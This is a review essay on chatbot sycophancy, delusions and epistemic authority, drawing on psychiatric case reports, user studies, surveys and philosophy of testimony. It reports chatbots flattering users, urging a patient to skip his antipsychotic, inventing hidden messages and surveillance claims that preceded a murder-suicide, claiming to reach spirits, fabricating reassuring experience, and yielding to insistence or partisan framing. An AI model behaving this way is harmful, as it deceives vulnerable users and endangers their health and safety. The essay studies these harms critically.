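Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old patient who already had delusions and used a chatbot mainly as a companion. He believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. After six weeks on an antipsychotic he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings alone with the chatbot, which he called Noah.

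After gaining a patient's trust, a peer-support worker learned that the patient considered Noah, a chatbot, "the only person that understands me". When the patient worried about his medication, the chatbot agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His illness had looked resistant to the drug, but part of the problem was probably that he wasn't taking it.

His doctors switched him to long-acting injections so that he no longer had to decide every day whether to take his medication. They talked about the harm Noah's advice had done and avoided arguing about whether the chatbot was right. They also explained that chatbots tend to agree with users, and helped him move towards an in-person support group. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he complained that the chatbot had misled him. This suggests he had relied on it for facts as well as company.

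### A formula and a receipt

Press cases usually lack a psychiatric examination, but some include long extracts from chats. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, summarise the case of Allan Brooks, an Ontario man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis. He first used ChatGPT for his son's school assignment. Within three weeks he was convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He became anxious and paranoid, and barely ate or slept. Augustin and colleagues cite a press report that he spent over 300 hours with the chatbot, an average of more than 14 hours a day if spread over three weeks.

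ChatGPT can usually explain school mathematics correctly, but that was poor evidence that it could recognise a discovery. He has since sued OpenAI, so some of what the public knows about his case comes from a party to a lawsuit.

A man named Soelberg used ChatGPT like a forensic expert. According to the reports that Augustin and colleagues cite, he asked it to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It praised his eye and claimed to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. When his mother got angry at him for switching off their shared printer, it suggested that her reaction fitted "someone protecting a surveillance asset". Soelberg, who had a history of alcohol problems and a previous suicide attempt, later killed his mother and himself, according to press reports.

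These replies did more than tell him he was right. They supplied invented evidence and turned an ordinary quarrel into more of it.

### Collections of cases

The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues looked for patterns in press reports. An early version of their work covered 17 cases from articles published between April and June 2025 (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025), and the later version covers 20. The recurring themes were a spiritual awakening or messianic mission, a belief that the AI was conscious or godlike, and romantic attachment to it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) adds persecution as a fourth theme in the same cases. Many people began with practical tasks and moved on to personal or philosophical questions before they became fixated.

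Journalists choose cases because they are dramatic, so these collections can't show how common each theme is. Tong and colleagues also warn that such reports can't reliably distinguish a psychotic illness that happens to feature AI from a strongly held idea that a chatbot has reinforced. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) say in *Delusions by design?* that the evidence points to chatbots reinforcing delusions rather than causing new cases of schizophrenia.

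According to Neuroscience News, researchers in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. These most often involved delusions or suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) note in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* that some of these patients used chatbots compulsively to seek reassurance.

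In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes contained relevant mentions of AI, and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Patients | Median age | In their first psychotic episode |
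|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 27.5 | 61% |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 36.5 | 29% |
| Neutral use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 29 | 18% |

The 61% figure is the share of patients in the first group who were having their first episode (17 of 28), not the share of first-episode patients affected by chatbots. Most of the 28 had a history of psychiatric problems, since 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital.

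*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) quotes Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, as saying that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about their strange experiences. If so, a chatbot has the most authority over people who don't yet have an explanation. But the pattern could also come from how clinicians write notes. Doctors have reason to ask about chatbots when they can't explain a new psychosis, but they may not look for another explanation when a patient has long-standing schizophrenia. Because some doctors may not ask, 28 patients is probably an undercount.

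Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Bergson and colleagues point out that the model was known for sycophancy. But more than half of the study period fell after that date, chatbot use was growing, and ChatGPT was identified in the notes for only 15 cases.

### Spiritual beliefs and delusions

Several of these people believed that they had a spiritual mission or could contact the dead. Neither belief is a delusion merely because it is unusual. Tong and colleagues quote DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, which defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. This definition depends on how someone holds a belief as well as on what they believe. For many religious beliefs there is no conflicting evidence, since nobody can show that God did not call a particular woman to the ministry.

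Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) report in *Playing with the dials of belief* that many chatbot users have experiences of "revelation" that need not be pathological and can bring renewed curiosity. Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether a dream was a message from God, and it tells both that it was. One discusses the dream with her priest and goes to work as usual. The other stops sleeping, gives away his savings and treats anyone who doubts him as an enemy. Only the second needs urgent help, but the chatbot had no grounds for either answer.

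Chatbots sometimes claim that they can contact spirits. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues recount a press report about "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother who first asked ChatGPT for marriage advice. She then asked whether it could reach other planes of reality, as a Ouija board is supposed to, and it replied that "the guardians are responding right now". She came to believe that one of the guardians was her true partner. Even a believer could object to the reply, because ChatGPT had no means of contacting spirits.

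The chatbot in Shah and Morrin's case made a different mistake. It suggested that the man's experience might be "spiritual, not pathological", but an experience can have spiritual meaning for someone who also needs treatment. The man later called his episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis" and continued to study consciousness after he recovered.

### Proposed mechanisms

Augustin and colleagues suggest that three features of chatbots combine in what they call an "amplification spiral". A chatbot copies the user's wording, builds new content from the user's life and ideas, and agrees without testing any of it against reality. In the Danish case, ChatGPT used the student's name for the movement, connected the movement to the news and told him his ideas were groundbreaking. A user may see his own ideas returned in greater detail and conclude that the chatbot has discovered something.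 Augustin and colleagues have separate evidence for each feature, but the claim that the three combine to produce delusions is a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why most users never develop delusions.

Other researchers compare the process to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person passes a delusion to another. Shah and Morrin note that the second person often has less epistemic authority than the first. With a chatbot, these roles are partly reversed, because the user may supply the original idea and then treat the chatbot as the authority that confirms it. Augustin and colleagues regard the comparison as a metaphor, since a chatbot has no beliefs of its own to pass on.

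Matthew Flathers and colleagues have proposed four roles that AI can play in psychosis. Bergson and colleagues applied these roles to their 28 patients, one of whom fitted none of them.

| Role | What it means | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | The AI worsens existing symptoms by confirming distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | The delusion is about the AI | 6 |
| Catalyst | The AI sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
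| Co-author | The user and the AI develop a harmful story over many exchanges | 0 |

No chatbot was classed as a co-author, probably because of what doctors write down. The Danish student and ChatGPT plainly developed a story together, but his doctors discovered this only when they read the log. The roles also overlap, since his case could count as both catalyst and co-author. The label "catalyst" isn't evidence that a chatbot set off an illness, because a rater who applies it has already judged that it did.

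Morrin and colleagues propose that people treat a chatbot's replies as testimony and give them weight according to how reliable they seem. Stimulants and other influences on brain chemistry might increase that weight, so that the same "you're right" changes belief more. This could help explain why Ms. A's technical knowledge didn't protect her, but nobody has measured how much weight patients give a chatbot's words. Morrin and colleagues also cite research in which people's willingness to take a model's advice depended more on how intelligent they thought it was than on whether they thought it was conscious. If that also holds for patients, a chatbot's perceived competence may matter more than its companionship.

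A chatbot may not need authority to feed mania. In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard suggests that chatbots are more likely to do so by raising mood and self-esteem, keeping up with racing thoughts, encouraging hypersexuality or reducing sleep. A chatbot could therefore harm an excited person by keeping them talking until morning, even if it never endorsed a false belief.

### Whether the illness comes first

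An emerging illness can also lead people to chatbots. The 19-year-old had delusions before he began spending his evenings with Noah. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode of psychosis often search online early on about their strange perceptions, and a chatbot can now replace the search engine. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* adds that psychotic disorders often begin at the ages when people use AI most. Some heavy users would therefore become ill even if chatbots had no effect.

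On this reading, chatbots mainly change what delusions are about, as radio and television once did. Pierre and colleagues take the possibility seriously but reject it as a full account of Ms. A's first episode, because ChatGPT answered and encouraged her, which a television can't do. Illness could also prompt chatbot use that then worsens the illness. Someone who is starting to feel that the world is strange may ask a chatbot for reassurance, receive a confident explanation and become more ill. The case reports better support the claim that chatbots can worsen an existing illness than the claim that they make healthy people psychotic.

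The order of events would help to separate the two readings. If the illness comes first, sleep and behaviour should change before chatbot use increases. Doctors could compare dated chat logs with phone records of sleep and movement, which are more reliable than a patient's memory. The effect of taking the chatbot away is another clue. Morrin and colleagues say that a short break weakens some users' conviction, while delusions that persist suggest an underlying vulnerability. But patients often lose access to the chatbot just as they start medication and begin to sleep again, so doctors would need to record each change separately.

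Population data could test the claim that chatbots change only the themes of delusions. If the claim is true, more patients should mention AI as its use spreads, but chatbots shouldn't increase the number of first episodes. If chatbots cause illness, first episodes should become more common among heavy users than among light users with similar histories.

Østergaard has called for controlled experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees, according to PsyPost. To keep such an experiment ethical, researchers could randomly offer some volunteers a less agreeable version of the chatbot they already use and see whether fewer of them develop delusions. Because psychosis is uncommon, the trial would need very many volunteers, or people known to be at high risk.

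## What users say in interviews and surveys

Chat logs and case reports record what a chatbot told people, but seldom why they found it convincing. When researchers ask, users mention the chatbot's wide knowledge, its lack of a stake in their lives, its memory of what they have told it, and how few people they could talk to. These can be good reasons to consult a chatbot without being good reasons to believe it when it agrees with them. For example, wide knowledge helps it explain what ADHD is but gives it no information about the woman with the lost keys.

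### Knowledge, impartiality and control

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept a diary of these conversations for two weeks and then gave an interview, and 22 also shared transcripts. Most were young and lived in the UK, and none was taking medication for their mental health.

All 24 participants valued the chatbot's convenience and the useful, personalised information it gave them. Seventeen felt safer from judgement or gossip than they would with a person. Some called the chatbot objective, but only a few gave a reason, which was that it wasn't human. A chatbot's answers can still be biased towards the user, even though it holds no grudge against the user's partner. In experiments, people often saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased.

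Seventeen participants said their trust grew as they learned to shape the replies. One liked a chatbot because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". Instructions can make a chatbot more useful, for instance by getting it to ask questions as a therapist would. But if a user has told it to be supportive, its support is weak evidence that she is right. Most participants also said they judged the replies for themselves. One described weighing a reply alongside other evidence, as "a really valuable data point", rather than letting it pre-empt that evidence.

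In one transcript, a participant who had cut off an abusive relative was afraid of being found. The chatbot answered that it had seen many people in that situation and that none had been found or harassed, though it had no such experience. In the interview, the same participant worried that AI might say things merely to comfort people and keep them as customers. The study doesn't show whether they recognised that risk in this reply.

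### LGBTQ+ users with nobody else to ask

Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. A lesbian participant from a rural, religious area had considered asking a chatbot about identifying as non-binary, and expected it to be less biased than the people nearby. Another participant had asked AI how their sexual orientation might change after transitioning, because they hadn't yet come out. Such users are comparing the chatbot with neighbours who might be hostile, not with an expert, so they can reasonably prefer it even if it is only a mediocre authority.

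One participant trusted an AI assistant partly because it "knows my history/context". A chatbot that remembers someone can give more relevant advice, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a matching user profile also made them agree more often when they shouldn't.

For *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots* (2024), Ma, Mei and colleagues interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ users and 13 other users in the United States. When one participant came out, friends said that being gay wasn't normal and was a mental problem. The participant asked a chatbot "is it normal to be gay?", and it replied that there was nothing wrong with them. Another participant said that putting her confusion about her sexuality into words felt like a weight lifting, whether or not the answer helped.

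How much to trust a chatbot in these conversations depends on the question. It can answer "is it normal to be gay?" from general knowledge, because medicine doesn't regard homosexuality as an illness. One woman asked whether she was still bisexual if she was with a man but attracted to both genders. A chatbot can explain how people use the word, but only she knows whom she is attracted to. Another woman rehearsed coming out to her brother, with the chatbot playing him. Her brother later reacted as kindly as he had in the rehearsal, but she called herself lucky, since the chatbot couldn't have predicted what he would do.

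Affirmation was often too general to be useful. Fifteen of the 18 LGBTQ+ participants were dissatisfied with the lack of personalisation, compared with five of the 13 others. When one man's colleagues stopped inviting him to lunch because he was gay, a chatbot told him to quit his job and improve himself. These interviews are from the early days of ChatGPT, and newer models may do better. But non-binary participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) also complained that ChatGPT reduced a non-binary person's identity to a struggle.

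Hobbs and colleagues estimated that, across 15 situations, LGBTQ+ participants were 8.5 percentage points less likely than others to have used a chatbot, even though some LGBTQ+ people have nobody else to ask. The estimate is uncertain because the comparison group had only 13 people. Only a third of transgender participants felt positive about chatbots, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ participants. Some worried about privacy, and one feared that the government might use chatbots to track transgender people.

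### Words for autism

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism from Reddit, X and Tumblr, focusing on people who identified themselves as autistic. Some said ChatGPT gave them precise words for experiences they had struggled to describe. Others recognised their own way of communicating in its replies. One person had it write a detailed questionnaire based on the DSM-5 criteria, and said the result confirmed "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic.

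The questionnaire may have helped that person notice relevant experiences, but it can't justify such certainty. Clinicians also consider other explanations and ask about early childhood, often with help from a relative. Another user warned that ChatGPT "is coded to agree with you", and a third had gotten ChatGPT to describe itself as "autism-adjacent". Since ChatGPT can be led to describe itself that way, its agreement with a user's self-description is weak evidence that the description is accurate.

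The study can't show how often ChatGPT is right about whether someone is autistic. It would not have included someone who asked ChatGPT about autism and decided they weren't autistic, or someone who believed its "yes" until a clinician disagreed. It included only people who still described themselves as autistic, whether or not ChatGPT's support for that description was well founded.

A chatbot that accepts an identity claim may also change its advice. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) reports interviews with 11 formally diagnosed autistic adults about how a model's advice changed when a user disclosed autism. One participant noticed examples in which the model praised other users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in. Another had assumed the model's reasoning was condescending, but became less critical after reading its explanation, which mentioned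 the autistic person's comfort. The advice itself had not changed, and the participant may have been reassured by a reason that had not influenced it.

### Faith and spiritual guidance

Religious users disagree about whether a chatbot should have any authority over belief. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and paraphrased the posts to protect users' privacy. A Buddhist with no suitable teacher nearby was content to have AI translate and explain a scripture, since it was better than nothing. Most people in the Muslim and Christian discussions were more sceptical. One Muslim warned that chatbots give wrong rulings on what is permitted and invent quotations to support them.

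A Christian user had started turning to ChatGPT more than to God when prayers seemed to go unanswered, and was worried because the advice helped. Better answers wouldn't remove this concern, because many believers think guidance should come from God, scripture or a religious community, even if a chatbot were reliable about doctrine.

Other users worried that ChatGPT only told people what they wanted to hear. One said it had convinced them that Islam was contradictory, but that it also seemed to be confirming conclusions they had already reached. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested how well eight AI systems counsel Muslims and found that all of them gave way when users insisted or made personal appeals. A devout user and a doubting one could therefore each press the same system until it agreed with them.

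### People who went through spirals

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had lost touch with reality during intense chatbot use. Many began with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or joint work on ambitious theories. Strong validation sometimes led them to see the chatbot as an "intellectual authority". Some pursued patents or contacted outsiders about their work.

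These participants wanted recognition as well as information. One said the chatbot played on people's desire for "discovery and visibility and validation", according to the study's conference poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*. Someone who longs to make a discovery needs a knowledgeable judge to confirm it, because praise from a friend who doesn't know the field wouldn't count. A chatbot that has already helped with real work can seem qualified to judge.

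The researchers recruited participants from an online community for people who had been through such spirals. People who still believe in their discoveries would have little reason to join, and members may come to explain their experiences in similar ways. Someone who says that a chatbot was "planting seeds of grandiosity" has already decided that it misled them. At the time, the same replies may have felt like a fair assessment of good work. Some participants kept using chatbots afterwards. One found them too useful for work to stop, and another tried to get a chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

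### Users who notice the flattery

Many users notice when an AI constantly agrees with them. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. They searched for words related to sycophancy, then read a selection closely and paraphrased what users had written.

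Some users noticed the same extravagant praise at the start of every reply. Others compared ChatGPT with other models or asked the same question again with a different slant. One person gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all.

Noticing this destroyed some users' trust. One complained that ChatGPT's assessments had become useless because it conceded every time they objected, even when they were wrong. Another had been sure that a project would succeed, but lost all motivation and gave up after learning about the flattery. Discounting ChatGPT's praise should have returned that person to their original opinion of the project, but they ended up with a lower one and may have abandoned a good idea as a result.

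Other users noticed the flattery and didn't mind it. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation found the affirmation comforting, and a few compared it to the unconditional acceptance that some therapists offer. Hobbs and colleagues found that the same person could both criticize and value this affirmation. One participant called chatbots "pandering" and another compared them to a "yes man", yet both also described them as an affirming place to vent. People can enjoy support without taking it as proof that they are right, although Fogg and Nass's experiment suggests that praise they know to be empty may still raise their opinion of themselves.

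One Reddit user skipped the compliments and read the rest. That saves time, but it offers little protection if the chatbot has also chosen its facts to suit the user. Another user avoided hinting at the answer they wanted. They would ask about the advantages and drawbacks of bananas rather than say that bananas had made them ill and ask whether they were allergic. This addresses how the chatbot selects facts, but it is harder to do with identity claims, since someone asking about her own symptoms can hardly avoid revealing what she suspects.

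Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 10% expressed positive ones. They counted words from lists, which can't reliably detect sarcasm, so these figures don't establish that opinion is evenly divided. A search for complaints about flattery also can't measure how many users never notice it.

### Trust in national surveys

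Americans are wary of AI in general but often satisfied with their own use of it. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, reports that nearly all those who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, and some use it to make their own diagnoses. But in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026), more people said that chatbots hurt than help those who turn to them for social and mental health support.

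Most people don't want AI to replace a doctor's judgement. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans generally accept AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis, but want a human to review its work. About 47% expect AI to worsen relationships between patients and doctors, and 10% expect it to improve them. A commercial poll described in Talker News' *Trust robots over doctors?* (2026) found that one in seven Americans trust chatbots as much as a doctor. Half of the poll's 2,000 respondents were recruited as millennial parents, so it is weaker evidence about the whole population.

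NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care, which fits what LGBTQ+ users said about having nobody else to ask. Trust is also limited outside medicine. A Gallup poll covered in ABC News' *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (2026) found that AI was far from the most trusted source of financial advice. Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

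We can't tell from these answers how someone will react when a chatbot agrees with what they believe about themselves. A person may distrust "AI" when a pollster asks but still believe a detailed reply about her own life. If the reply was wrong and she never found out, she would probably still call it helpful in a survey.

### What people misjudge about themselves

People's accounts of their own chatbot use can be badly wrong. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 regular users how they used AI for personal questions, then compared the answers with about 140,000 messages from the users' chat histories. A language model separated requests for a verdict, decision or ready-made personal message from requests for help in thinking. A user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is requesting a verdict, while one who asks what might make such criticism fair still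 makes the judgement.

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most common kind of request. Participants ranked asking AI to make decisions as the third most common, but it was the most common. They ranked asking for different perspectives on a judgement second, but it was second to last. When they saw the analysis, 51 accepted it as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I doubt myself a LOT", and linked this to asking AI what to think or do.

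Some of the mismatch may have arisen because participants and the model understood the categories differently. The volunteers were also unusual, since only 52 of the 932 people who started the screening survey finished the study. And a user may ask for a verdict, such as whether her manager was unfair, and then disagree with it.

In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a personal decision with a partner labelled as either AI or human. Every partner was an AI. People asked for a verdict or decision in 20% of messages to the "AI" and 11% of messages to the "human". They may expect AI to have answers, or feel less awkward demanding them. The difference could also come from the partners' behaviour, because the researchers told the "human" version to act like another participant.

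If people misremember what they asked for, they may be even less reliable about what persuaded them. The woman with the lost keys might say she believed the chatbot because it knew so much about ADHD, even if a leaflet listing the same symptoms would have convinced her just as well. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people may also have given an affirming chatbot too much credit for their confidence.

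What people say they want from AI may also depend on when researchers ask. Just after seeing how often they had asked AI to decide for them, the 52 people who shared their chat histories said what kind of help they wanted from it with personal questions. Only six leaned towards having AI tell them what to do, 22 preferred help reaching their own conclusions, and 24 wanted an equal balance.

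## Whether a chatbot should stay neutral, affirm or argue

When a user writes, "I've stopped believing in God. Am I right?", even a chatbot that leaves decisions to its users has to say something. It could stay neutral by setting out the main arguments on each side and letting the user decide. It could affirm the user by accepting what they say about themselves and supporting them. Or it could argue, saying which of the user's reasons are weak and disagreeing where it has grounds to. Each approach has serious defenders, who disagree partly about how much weight anyone should give to what a chatbot says.

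### Whether an authority's word should replace your own reasons

According to Zagzebski's pre-emption thesis, an authority's word replaces all your own reasons on a question. Her main argument, adapted from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, concerns track records. Suppose an adviser answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 60% correctly, and your mistakes are independent. You will disagree on 42% of the questions, and the adviser will be right about 86% of the time when you do. If you overrule the adviser, you will usually swap a right answer for a wrong one, unless you can spot the adviser's mistakes.

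Another philosopher, Arnon Keren, objected that people can also suspend judgement. If you withheld belief whenever you and the adviser disagreed, you would miss some truths but avoid some errors. Zagzebski replied that an authority can suspend judgement too, so you still do best by believing when the authority believes and withholding when it withholds. Her reply depends on the authority admitting when the evidence is inconclusive, which a chatbot doesn't do when it gives a stranger a confident "yes" about her diagnosis.

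On the rival total-evidence view, you add an authority's word to your other evidence, even if it outweighs most of it. The two views give different results when you and the adviser agree. In the example above, an answer you both reached independently has a 93% chance of being right, but if you discarded your own reasons, your confidence would stay at 90%. Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that pre-emption is especially problematic when a person and an authority already share a belief, as they seem to whenever a chatbot endorses what a user thinks. But the extra three percentage points depend on independence, and a chatbot that agrees in order to flatter the user hasn't reached its answer independently.

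Lange applied this dispute to AI in October 2025 and concluded that the usual objections to pre-emption are stronger for machines than for people. Because an AI system is so often right, users may assume that it has already considered their own reasons. It can also shape what they read and believe without their noticing, whereas followers of a human authority can at least notice when that person is inconsistent. And many systems give answers without reasons, so users who give up their own reasons are left with none. This last objection applies more to a program that reads X-rays than to a chatbot, which readily gives reasons, though they may not be the ones behind its answer.

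Lange instead proposes a total-evidence view, on which people should normally defer to an AI system that has proved reliable, but withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds. The table applies these conditions to the woman with the lost keys.

| Lange's condition for withholding deference | The woman's case |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | She has seen no evidence that the chatbot can diagnose people from a short message |
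| The system shows systematic bias or recurring errors | Chatbots tend to agree with their users |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | This would apply if a clinician examined her and disagreed |
| The user has reasons the system probably didn't consider | She knows about her sleep and her schooldays, and mentioned neither |

At least three of the conditions hold before she has seen anyone, so she shouldn't defer. Lange thinks that few current AI systems deserve deference, and that the best candidates are narrow ones, such as clinically tested programs for reading medical images.

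The two camps overlap. When none of Lange's four conditions applies, the rule is to defer, which in practice is much like pre-emption. Hexsel defends a version of pre-emption that lets laypeople disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases, and argues that it need not leave them defenseless against authorities who exploit their trust. The dispute matters most for well-tested systems. On either view, a chatbot's opinion about a stranger's identity deserves little weight.

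### Why deferring on moral questions seems odd

Most people see nothing strange in believing a doctor about a rash, but many philosophers find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong just because someone else says so. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes this asymmetry as a puzzle and notes some widely accepted exceptions. Children may take moral beliefs on trust, and perhaps so may adults with good reason to think their own judgement is biased. In one example, a man named Peter should have accepted women's word that certain men were sexist, even though he couldn't see it himself.

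One explanation of what is wrong with moral deference, given in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, is that people who defer on a moral question usually defer to someone no better placed to judge than they are. On that account, the objection to deferring to a chatbot depends on whether the chatbot is better placed to judge than its user. A language model has processed far more moral philosophy than any user has read, but in a family quarrel it has far less information about the family than the user does. *A plea for moral deference* rejects the assumption that there is anything wrong with moral deference.

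Zagzebski accepts that people can rationally take a moral belief on authority. But she says they can't get moral understanding that way, although other people can help them towards it. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he owes his brother an apology. He may be right to believe it and apologise, but if he doesn't see why he owed the apology, he won't recognise the next time he owes one.

Experts also disagree about many of the questions that matter most to people. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Jennifer Lackey considers whether anyone can be an expert on such a question. One answer is that widespread disagreement threatens knowledge of primary questions, such as whether God exists, but not of secondary ones, such as what the main arguments are and who accepts them. On this view, a chatbot could be a good authority on the arguments about God but not on whether God exists, which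 gives it a reason to present the arguments without taking a side.

### The case for neutrality

Defenders of neutrality also worry about scale. A teacher who nudges pupils towards atheism reaches a few hundred people, and a teacher elsewhere may be nudging others towards faith. A chatbot with a billion users could push far more people in the same direction.

Sharma and colleagues add that each person has to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for the user's risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could give that person accurate facts about the forest and still pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife, or the reverse.

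*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measurable definition of a neutral reply. Researchers ask people on each side of an issue how much they approve of each reply, and discard any reply if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Of the replies that remain, the neutral one has the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

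Suppose a one-sided reply on gun control gets 80% approval from one side and 40% from the other, a balanced reply gets 70% and 68%, and a refusal gets 45% from both. Both sides approve of the refusal equally, but it doesn't count as neutral because both prefer the balanced reply. Of the other two, the balanced reply has the smaller gap in approval between the sides, so it counts as neutral.

Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate replies on 20 divisive issues. On every issue, at least one reply earned high approval from both sides. The most successful format gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On average, the two sides' approval of these balanced replies differed by less than 5%, and the replies scored less than 10% below ones that argued only for the rater's side. People apparently don't need a chatbot to agree with them to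 approve of its answer.

Stray and colleagues compare a neutral AI to a mediator, who needs the trust of both sides to be useful. They would rather have an AI that everyone trusts than rival AIs that each serve one camp, though they also see good arguments for AI designed for advocacy.

Approval is a risky standard, however, because it can reward sycophancy. A reply could please both sides by leaving out a fact that neither wants to hear. Stray and colleagues reduce this risk by studying only disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and not factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing, where giving each side equal space would create a false balance. Their method can't be used on most identity claims, because there are no two camps to poll about whether a particular man has a gift for physics.

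Neutrality is also hard to achieve. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested how AI systems answered questions about abortion when users stated different political identities. When the systems answered, all but Gemma shifted towards the user's side. DeepSeek refused most of the questions, but the answers it gave were strongly anti-abortion for strong conservatives and liberal for everyone else. A system that refuses most questions can therefore still tell people what they want to hear when it answers.

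A neutral tone can disguise persuasion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) includes instructions for a chatbot to stay calm, respectful and neutral, avoid taking sides, and never say which way it was guiding the user. People who judge impartiality by tone would have had trouble detecting its aim.

When a chatbot that users see as impartial sincerely replies that "reasonable people disagree", they may believe on its authority that the question is open. They may also take neutral replies as approval, as participants did in the experiments on quarrels. A defender of neutrality can reasonably answer that a chatbot should call a question open only when it is, and should say outright that it isn't endorsing the user's view. But neutrality then depends on judging which questions are open, and people disagree about that too.

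### The case for affirmation

The case for affirmation is strongest when people speak about themselves. Talia Mae Bettcher's *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009) argues that trans people have first-person authority over their own gender. *First-Person Authority over Gender* (Woollard, 2026) distinguishes three things this could mean. The authority could be ethical, so that others ought to accept what someone says about their gender; epistemic, so that the person's word is the best evidence others have; or metaphysical, so that successfully claiming a gender makes the claim true.

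Woollard defends all three, with exceptions. In the communities Bettcher describes, someone who says "I am a woman" is taking on a category rather than reporting a fact they have discovered. Similarly, someone who calls herself a philosopher commits to taking philosophy's standards seriously but remains free to challenge them. The claim to be a woman can fail if it conflicts with the speaker's overall pattern of actions and commitments. But outsiders rarely know enough to judge that, and trying to find out would usually invade the person's privacy.

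A claim can be true even if the person making it explains it badly. Woollard gives the analogy of a woman who, when pressed to say why she loves her partner, answers that he does the dishes every night. A hostile questioner might conclude that she only values the help, and miss that doing the dishes shows his commitment to being an equal partner. A chatbot that cross-examined users about their gender could make the same mistake.

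Withholding recognition can also wrong people. In *You Think You Know Someone*, Henckel (2025) describes how prejudiced listeners dismiss or disbelieve trans people's statements about their gender, and calls this an everyday injustice. Woollard discusses an example by Gus Turyn in which Dana politely uses "they" for Chris, who is nonbinary, while privately believing that Chris is a man. Turyn thinks Chris would have reason to feel hurt on finding out. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it can't privately doubt Chris's gender, but its recognition may also be worth less than a friend's for the same reason.

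*Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* objects that the epistemic version of these accounts overstates how reliable people are about themselves, and that the ethical version imposes too strong a duty on everyone else. It proposes a weaker authority, under which people earn a right to recognition if they can defend their claim against challenges. Woollard's account describes settings that already accept this way of speaking about gender, but acknowledges that many people reject it altogether.

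Another argument for affirmation comes from psychotherapy. The influential therapist Carl Rogers held that clients change when a therapist accepts them without conditions. Sharma and colleagues cite his work on the aim of restoring people's ability to sense their own values and act on them. But a therapist can accept clients without endorsing what they say. She can accept that a client feels worthless without agreeing that he is, or hear that a client hates her mother without calling the mother hateful. Rogers's approach therefore offers little support for a chatbot that tells users they are right, and it also counts against one that tells them who they are.

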